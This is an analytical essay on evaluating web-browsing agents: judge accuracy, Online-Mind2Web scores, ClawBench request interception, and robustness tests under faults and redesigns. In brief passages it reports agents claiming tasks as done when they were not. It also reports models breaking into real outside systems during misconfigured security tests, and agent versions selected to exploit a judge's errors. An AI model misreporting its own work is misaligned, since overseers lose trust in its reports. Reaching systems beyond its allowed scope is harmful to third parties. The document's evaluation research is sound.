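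Xue and colleagues' benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 websites. They kept 167 Mind2Web tasks that still worked, rewrote 24 others, took 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones. They sorted the tasks by the number of steps a person needed: 83 easy tasks (up to five steps), 143 medium ones (six to ten) and 74 hard ones. When a task expires, they promise to replace it with one of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark's size and mix constant, although two tasks with the same number of steps can differ a lot in difficulty.

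Agents must start on the named site and may not use Google. To show why this rule matters, Xue and colleagues wrote a simple program that searched Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web.

Their judge, WebJudge, works in three steps. For the London booking from *REAL*, they would go roughly like this:

1. **Key points.** A model reads the instruction and lists what success requires: the last London stay with at least 4.5 stars, the dates 12 to 14 December, a completed booking, and a message that mentions the earlier stay.
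2. **Key screenshots.** The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. The home page might get a 1 and the confirmation page a 5. WebJudge keeps only the screenshots that reach a chosen threshold.
3. **Verdict.** The model receives the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure".

The second step matters most for long runs. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots, too many for a judge that takes them all at once. WebJudge's agreement with people stayed fairly high even on 80-step runs, while the two older judges' agreement fell. But selecting screenshots can also discard evidence. If the model gives the list of past trips a low rating, the final step can't confirm that the agent chose the right flat.

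WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final answer, and the OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that runs the leaderboard, tells developers to leave out everything the agent wrote. This rule still makes sense because recent agents often fail to report their own mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the top models score 98% on 52 office tasks but usually describe their work as done even when it contains a mistake. When a task asks for a fact, however, WebJudge can miss an error, because an agent can open the right page and then report the wrong number.

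A model judge needs no stored answer, so it can still score runs after prices or layouts change, but it can use only what the screenshots show. If the task is to find the cheapest hotel and the agent never sorted the list by price, neither a model nor a person can tell from the recording whether a cheaper one existed.

### What 85% agreement means

Xue and colleagues had at least two people label every run by six agents, and a third settled disagreements. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge matched the human verdict on 85.7% of runs. A version that uses a small, specially trained model to select screenshots reached 87.0%.

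| Agent | Success rate from human review | Success rate from WebJudge (o4-mini) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | −3.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | −9.0 |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | −0.7 |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | −4.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | −5.0 |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | −1.0 |

The average difference is only 3.8 points, although about 14% of the verdicts were wrong, because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. For Operator, WebJudge disagreed with people on about 49 of 300 runs and passed nine fewer runs than they did. It must therefore have failed about 29 successful runs and passed about 20 failed ones, which gives a false negative rate of about 16% and a false positive rate of about 17%.

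A different judge model can agree with people nearly as often but make the opposite errors. With GPT-4o, WebJudge agreed with people on 81.8% of Operator's runs but gave Operator a score of 71.8%, more than ten points too high. That implies about 43 wrong passes and 12 wrong failures. The leaderboard's rules therefore require o4-mini, which is stricter. A developer who reports only "scored with WebJudge" leaves out which model was used, and that choice can change the result by more than 13 points.

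The table also shows that WebJudge can distort comparisons between agents with similar scores. Operator led Claude Computer Use 3.7 by five points in human review but by 11 under WebJudge. Among the four weaker agents, Agent-E came last in human review but second under WebJudge. Human reviewers had placed all four within 2.7 points of each other, and WebJudge's bias varied by more than that between agents.

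Even a judge with no bias would blur small gaps. Suppose it gets 14.3% of its verdicts wrong, with equal numbers of wrong passes and wrong failures, and the errors are independent. The standard deviation of the resulting error in one agent's score over 300 tasks is

√(0.143 / 300) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. For the difference between two agents it is about 3.1 points. A lead of two or three points could easily come from the judge alone, before counting the agents' own variation from run to run.

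The bias seems to have grown as agents improved. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) gives human-review and WebJudge scores for three agents: 78.7% and 64.7% for Yutori's own Navigator, 69.0% and 57.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and 61.0% and 47.7% for Claude 4.0. These differences of 12 to 14 points are more than three times the average in the original study. A strict judge lowers a strong agent's score more because there are more successes for it to reject. With the error rates calculated for Operator, an agent that completed 97% of the tasks would score about 82%.

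### From 61% to 97%

By early 2025, the developers of Operator and Browser Use had reported scores close to 90% on WebVoyager, and one version of Google's Project Mariner had reached 90.5%. On Online-Mind2Web, human reviewers judged 61.3% of Operator's runs and 30.0% of Browser Use's successful. Much of the apparent progress had come from easy tasks, removed tasks and lenient scoring.

That conclusion applied to the agents of 2025. By November 2026, the best scores on Online-Mind2Web were above 97%.

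| Agent | Score | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff, from the company Hark | 97.67% | Human reviewers |
| Navigator n1.5, from Yutori | 97.3% | Human reviewers |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | A model judge built by the developer |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | Not published |

The first two scores come from *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* by Careerflow, a company that now carries out human review for the leaderboard. Several reviewers judge each run, and a further check resolves disagreements. Careerflow charges the developer $3,500 for a full set of 300 runs, or just under $12 each. According to Careerflow, the developer of another agent, Blink, reports a perfect score. Reviewers can't tell from a developer's submitted recordings alone whether the developer repeated a failed run.

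At this level, the benchmark can no longer rank the leaders. Handoff and Navigator differ by about one task, and reviewers can disagree about more tasks than that. Yutori (2026) first scored Navigator at 94.5% in its own evaluation, and outside reviewers raised the score to 97.3%, a change of about eight tasks. When two agents each complete about 97% of 300 tasks, a difference of up to nearly three points could easily be due to chance.

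Browser Use's 97% raises a different problem, because the team also used its judge to choose between versions of the agent, and repeated selection favours versions that exploit the judge's mistakes. The team had a good reason to build its own judge. Müller writes in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* that the agent now uses Python to extract data from pages, and that a judge looking for evidence in screenshots would treat the correct results as made up. The new judge can use tools to examine a run, and the team adjusted it to match human verdicts. Müller held back some tasks from the selection process to limit overfitting, and published the individual results so that other people can check the verdicts.

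Browser Use's few failures came from ambiguous instructions and from sites that were unavailable or had changed since the benchmark's release. If that is right, most of the gap between 97% and 100% comes from problems with the tasks. OpenAI's score of 92.8% for GPT-5.4, using only screenshots, is harder to interpret because OpenAI hasn't published the judge or the individual results.

One model's scores vary widely with the set-up. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton project that runs agents independently, reports 36.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 with the SeeAct software and 40.0% with Browser Use's. Yutori reports 47.7% for Claude 4.0 when WebJudge scores the runs and 61.0% when people do. More independent runs would help settle the newer claims, but the Princeton project has paused adding models, according to its page, *Online Mind2Web*.

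### Blocking the last request

Most tasks on live benchmarks only involve finding information, because a test that books a flat or sends a job application affects other people. Mistakes in a test set-up can also affect outsiders. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected a supposed simulation to the internet.

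*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tests agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites, including purchases, reservations and applications. For each task, a person first completes it and identifies the request that makes it final, such as the one that places an order. The test software records that request's address, method and required fields. When an agent sends a matching request, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site. The agent's other requests go through, so it encounters the site's real forms, error messages and bot defences.

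A model judge then decides whether the run passes. It can draw on five layers of evidence:

- a video of the session
- a screenshot for each action
- the network traffic
- the agent's messages
- the low-level browser actions, such as clicks and keystrokes

The judge also receives the person's run as a reference, but the agent may take a different route to the same result.

An intercepted request proves that the agent tried to submit particular values, so it can show that the agent chose the right product and address when a final screenshot may not. Like a form submission scored during replay, it can't show that the site would have accepted those values. The judge also has to examine the request's contents, because a matching request may be incomplete. On the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, the checkout page sent a matching request while the address fields were still empty, and the agent never finished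 the form. On DoorDash, an agent declared its order correct and then sent a request without the required cart number.

Interception also played a smaller part in the results than the design suggests. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on all 153 tasks, 1,224 runs in total. The software intercepted a final request in 111 runs, but the published success rates correspond to 215 passes, so at least 104 passes had no intercepted request. The rules allow such a pass when the agent completes every earlier step and is then blocked at an accepted stopping point, but the verdict on those runs depends entirely on how the judge read the trace.

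The method also doesn't make live testing safe in general. It covers only one request per task, and Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks with several irreversible steps. The London task wouldn't qualify, because the agent has to book a flat and then send a message. In the human runs, the software blocked every final request without blocking ordinary navigation. The researchers also inspected 464 other requests from the agents' runs that contained words such as "submit" or "payment", and found none that committed an irreversible action. But if a later redesign changed the address to which a shop sends orders, the old pattern wouldn't match, and the next agent might buy something.

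The judge agreed with human reviewers on 93.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's, but the second figure is misleading. Of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, the judge passed 10 and the reviewers passed 13. They disagreed on 23, the sum of those two counts, so the published figures imply that they didn't agree on a single success. A judge that failed every run would have matched the reviewers 91.5% of the time. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are much better evidence that the judge works, because it passed 51 runs and the reviewers passed 53, with 47 in common. When an agent rarely succeeds, testers need to report agreement on the successes separately.

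Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 33.3%. GPT-5.4 had 6.5%, although OpenAI reported 92.8% for it on Online-Mind2Web. The two GPT-5.4 figures measure quite different things. All eight models used the same general-purpose agent software, and GPT-5.4 typically stopped after about four actions, so its 6.5% is weak evidence of how well it can fill in a form. Bot defences also lowered the results. In a sample of 26 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight ran into bot defences and seven others stopped just before the final submission. Under Akkil and colleagues' rules, a person could have solved some of the CAPTCHAs for the agent, which would probably have scored higher.

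## Testing agents under controlled page changes

A frozen environment makes runs comparable, but an agent can score well on one fixed page and fail when the page changes. Suppose an agent reliably books a London flat on a replica of a booking site. On the real site, a cookie notice may cover the button, the page may fail to load the first time, or a redesign may have hidden the calendar behind an icon. The replica score doesn't measure how the agent handles these cases.

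Akkil and colleagues, who favour live testing, object that mock sites have few designs and few kinds of interaction, and that recorded sites restrict exploration. *WebForge* argues that controlled sites are unrealistically clean, without pop-ups, cookie notices or network delays, and that testing on them overstates how robust agents are.

Testers usually change the page deliberately while keeping the task and its ground truth fixed. If a tester moves the calendar on a booking page, the correct outcome is still the same booking, so any drop in success comes from the move or from chance. On a live site, several things may change at once, which makes the cause of a drop harder to identify.

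This method provides only part of what a tester needs to estimate live performance. Let *w*ᵥ be the share of live runs in which condition *v* occurs, and *p*ᵥ the agent's success rate under that condition. Then

live success rate = Σᵥ wᵥ × pᵥ

Tests in a frozen environment measure the agent's success rate *p*ᵥ under one condition, usually the clean page. Controlled changes measure it under other conditions, but the weights, meaning how often each condition occurs, have to come from the live web. Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks on clean pages and 20% when a page fails on its first load. Its overall success rate is 78.8% if such failures affect 2% of runs, and 62% if they affect 30%.

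### Network errors, late scripts and pop-ups

*WAREX* puts a proxy between the agent and the sites of an existing benchmark, as traffic replay does, but uses it to alter selected responses. The tester chooses a fault and decides when it occurs, such as on the first load of a certain page, on every third load, or at random. The main experiments used three faults:

- a network error, which delays the page by ten seconds and then shows an error page
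- a server error, with the general failure code 500
- a ten-second delay to script files, which can leave buttons dead or images missing

A person would normally reload the page in all three cases. Every test used GPT-4o, but each benchmark had its own agent software: SteP on 660 WebArena tasks, a basic demonstration agent on REAL's 112 tasks, and WebVoyager's default agent on its 643 tasks. The table gives success rates with and without an added instruction to reload after an error.

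| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, with instruction | Server error | Server error, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebArena, the agent mostly gave up after a network error, averaging about three actions per task, compared with 13 without a fault. WebVoyager's agent kept trying. Its software sends it to Google after an error, which helps when one site's server fails but not when the whole connection seems to be down.

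On WebVoyager, a single instruction restored almost all of the success rate lost to the faults, so the tasks were still possible. On REAL, the same instruction didn't help with network errors. The agent took as many actions as it did without a fault, but it completed four of 112 tasks with the instruction and five without it. Human runs under the same faults would show whether the other tasks were still possible.

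The effect of late scripts depended partly on the software that controls the browser, so the model doesn't explain the whole drop in performance. Delays of more than five seconds hurt the two agents that use the Playwright library, while WebVoyager's agent, which uses Selenium, got worse only after 30 seconds.

The pop-up experiment used only REAL. A pop-up offered free bitcoin, and its button led to an unrelated prank site. GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 of 112 tasks, GPT-OSS (20B) in 110 and Qwen2.5-VL (72B) in 97. Some agents then continued the task on the prank site, and one searched for a laptop there. Harmless pop-ups with a close button usually caused no trouble.

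GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its success rates were low even without faults, so these results are weak evidence of how current agents would handle faults. The weights are also uncertain, because *WAREX* supports its claim that such faults are common with studies from 2005 to 2011.

The 2026 journal version of *WAREX* also uses the faults for training. Fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-8B on runs that include a failure and a recovery raised its recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms, which could mean a rise from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%.

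### Changes to layout, clicks and reliability

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 149 tasks on ten imitation sites, including sites for shopping, email, restaurant booking and file storage. Each task was run on a clean site and under six kinds of change. The table gives the average results of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Condition | What changes | Average checkpoint pass rate |
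|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9% |
| Noisy page code | The DOM contains decoy elements, split text and altered attributes | 49.8% |
| Failed actions | Clicks and text entries fail at random, with a probability of 35% | 46.1% |
| Distorted layout | Elements move or rotate, and text changes size | 45.8% |
| Pop-ups | Windows with varying prompts interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| Announced double click | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page explains this | 31.3% |
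| Unannounced double click | The same, without an explanation | 26.2% |

The clean average comes from the eight published scores; the paper's text gives 54.3%. The pass rate counts milestones, such as reaching the right page, filling in the required fields or triggering the final action, which a script checks for in the DOM after every action. In the London task, an agent that found the flat and entered the dates but never booked would still earn credit, so the share of fully completed tasks is probably lower.

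Graduate students passed every checkpoint under every condition, which shows that the tasks were still possible after the changes. When actions failed at random, the students' average rose from 7.0 steps to 10.3. If each action fails with probability 0.35, a person who retries until it works needs an average of 1/(1 − 0.35), or 1.54, attempts per action, so seven actions become about 10.8. The students probably just repeated failed actions.

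The models also repeated actions, often when repetition couldn't help. In the double-click conditions, about 96% of runs contained identical consecutive actions, compared with 58% on the clean sites. One run had 92 identical actions in a row. Agents also claimed success on up to 5.3 times as many tasks as they had completed.

Some models handled the page changes much better than expected from their scores on the clean sites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Opus 4.5 by 2.5 points on the clean sites but trailed it by 7.4 points with announced double clicks. A tester choosing by clean score alone would have picked Sonnet, which adapted less well.

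These drops measure how well agents adapt to unfamiliar behaviour. They are a poor estimate of how much performance falls on the live web, where few buttons need a double click and working sites don't ignore a third of all clicks. Bai and colleagues describe their changes as controlled abstractions. They applied each change separately and at one intensity, while a real page may combine a cookie notice with a slow script.

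*WebForge* builds the interference into the benchmark permanently. A coding agent adds pop-up advertisements, cookie prompts and delays to generated sites, and another agent then carries out the intended solution to each task in a browser. The benchmark keeps only the 934 of 1,260 tasks that the second agent could complete. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 75.9%. A tester would also have to run the same tasks without the interference to learn how many of the model's failures it caused.

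### One site in six designs

TimeWarp, which Ishmam and Marino released in March 2026, tests how agents cope with website redesigns. It has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. Five follow designs from about 2000 to 2025, and the sixth is a plain modern or research interface. The content and the 231 tasks are the same in every version, which gives 1,386 combinations of task and design.

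The changes affect how an agent must work as well as how the page looks. An agent must click an icon before it can type a search on the 2024 news site. The shop's early designs put product details on separate pages, while later ones use tabs within a page, and the 2025 design adds pop-up advertisements. Ishmam and Marino consulted the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old pages, when they recreated the designs. They didn't test agents on the archived pages, partly because the archive limits the rate of requests and returns an error for any page it hasn't saved.

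Like WebPageBench's event log, the checks don't depend on the layout, because they use only the agent's reply. When an agent places an order, the shop computes a confirmation code from the product and the chosen option. The agent reports the code, and a program compares it with the expected one. Programs check 229 of the 231 tasks, and a model judge scores the other two, which require a subjective comparison.

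Ishmam and Marino report that the programs agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of 768 runs by a GPT-5 agent that followed human-edited plans. The judge had passed 757 of those runs, so a check that passed everything would have agreed on 98.57%. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the programs catch failures. Another test, in which each program had to accept three correct answers in different wordings and reject three plausible wrong ones, gives better evidence.

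People completed 97.1% of tasks on each of the six designs. The figures are identical partly because participants tried all six designs only for tasks they had failed or the researchers considered difficult, and did each of the other tasks on only one design.

The open models did much worse. Qwen3-VL 8B, working from screenshots with numbered labels on the page elements, completed 2.6% of tasks on the oldest designs and 21.4% on the fourth, a spread of 18.8 points. When it read the HTML instead, the spread was 7.4 points. Each score comes from 309 runs, three for each of 103 test tasks. At a success rate of about 20%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about six points between the best and worst of six identical designs. The 18.8-point spread clearly reflects differences between the designs, but most of the 7.4-point spread could be noise.

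Ishmam and Marino also report a flip rate, the share of tasks that an agent solves on at least one design and fails on at least one other. For Qwen3 4B, a text-only model, it fell from 75.3% to 63.8% after training. They treat a flip as evidence that the design caused the failure, but an inconsistent agent can flip without any change. If an agent had a 30% chance of solving each task on each of six identical designs, its flip rate would be

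1 − 0.3⁶ − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

Repeated runs on the same design would show how many flips to expect from chance.

The training results are the strongest evidence against relying on one frozen page. The table lists Qwen3 4B's success rates on the six designs, ordered by age except for the plain design.

| Training | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
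| First design only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| First five designs | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest design barely helped on that design and roughly halved the success rate on the fifth. Training on five designs helped on all six, including the plain one, which the model hadn't seen in training. The five-design training set was also about five times as large, so the variety of designs may not explain the whole gain. Performance levelled off as Ishmam and Marino added more data from a single design, but they also changed the training method in that comparison.

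TimeWarp covers only three sites and only models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Larger models may handle redesigns better, and a site's next design may differ from all its past ones.

### Training that transfers to live sites

A controlled environment can be useful for training even if its scores predict live performance poorly. For example, an agent might learn to use date pickers on an imitation site and then use them on real sites, even though the imitation is far easier.

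Kar and colleagues provide the best evidence of transfer. They trained one version of their 8-billion-parameter model on recorded sites and another on synthetic sites written by a coding agent, then tested both on live benchmarks.

| Training sites | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.6% | 21.8% | 24.1% |
| Recorded | 35.3% | 30.2% | 35.8% |
| Synthetic | 39.2% | 33.5% | 34.2% |

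Both versions improved by at least 6.7 points on every benchmark. In a separate test on Online-Mind2Web, reinforcement learning also helped when the agent hadn't first been trained to imitate successful runs, so practice in controlled environments accounts for at least some of the gain. Kar and colleagues tried several mixtures of recorded and synthetic sites, but none improved the results further.

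Kar and colleagues built the synthetic sites around skills from Online-Mind2Web tasks, which may explain some of the 3.9-point lead over recorded sites on that benchmark. This is less likely to explain the 3.3-point lead on WebTailBench.

Srivastava and colleagues raised an open model's score on WARC-Bench to 52.8% by training it on archived pages, but a gain on archived pages isn't evidence that a model will do better on live ones.

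### Predicting a live score

Kar and colleagues also tested six models on synthetic and live sites, so the scores can be compared directly. The synthetic test has 500 tasks on sites kept out of training. The last column is the average of the three live benchmarks.

| Model | Synthetic sites | Live benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, base | 30.0% | 8.3% |
| 2B, trained | 50.1% | 19.7% |
| 4B, base | 51.6% | 18.8% |
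| 8B, base | 56.9% | 24.8% |
| 4B, trained | 64.2% | 28.9% |
| 8B, trained | 70.6% | 35.6% |

The order is nearly the same in both columns, and the correlation is about 0.99. The live scores are 22 to 35 points lower, so a synthetic score can't replace a live one. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between synthetic and real sites remains.

The 2B model scores similarly to the base 4B model on both synthetic and live sites, although only the 2B model was trained on synthetic ones. This suggests that training on synthetic sites does not raise a model's synthetic score more than its live score.

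Still, all six models belong to one family and differ mainly in size and training. Bigger and better-trained models tend to do better on almost any web benchmark, so a high correlation is unsurprising and doesn't show that a synthetic test could rank two strong agents from different companies.

*WebChoreArena* (2025) has 532 tedious tasks on WebArena's hosted sites, such as counting a user's posts in each forum, and adds 70 tasks on real websites. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the hosted sites and 5.7% on the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% and 24.3%, and GPT-5 scored 48.3% and 31.4%.

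The three models rank in the same order on both kinds of site, but GPT-5 completed only five more of the 70 tasks on real sites than Gemini, which could easily be due to chance. The lower scores on real sites are also hard to interpret because the two sets contain different tasks, real sites often blocked the agents, and changing content made some answers hard to verify.

Robotics researchers have tested predictions of this kind more thoroughly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, cites a simulator whose scores for eight robot-control policies correlated at 0.989 with a leaderboard of real trials. It also describes SureSim, which combines many simulated trials with a few tasks attempted in both simulation and reality.

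A simple version for web agents would start with the success rate on a large set of replica tasks, S̄, and correct it with *n* other tasks that the agent attempts both on the replica and on the live site:

live estimate = S̄ + (1/n) × Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Sᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is 1 if the agent completes task *i* on the live site and 0 if it doesn't, and Sᵢ is the same for the replica. Suppose an agent completes 70% of 1,000 replica tasks, and on 100 paired tasks it succeeds 72 times on the replica and 60 times live. The estimate is 70% − 12%, or 58%.

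The replica runs make the estimate more precise only if live and replica outcomes usually agree on individual tasks. If they differ on 24 of the 100 paired tasks, the standard error is 5.0 points, slightly worse than the 4.9 points from the 100 live runs alone. If they differ on 14, it falls to 3.8 points. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, extra simulated trials in SureSim likewise don't improve precision when simulated outcomes predict real ones poorly.

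Neither Kar and colleagues nor *WebChoreArena* paired individual tasks in this way. A tester could do this with WebHarbor's copies of the 15 WebVoyager sites for tasks that only require finding information, but would have to account for answers that have changed on the live sites.
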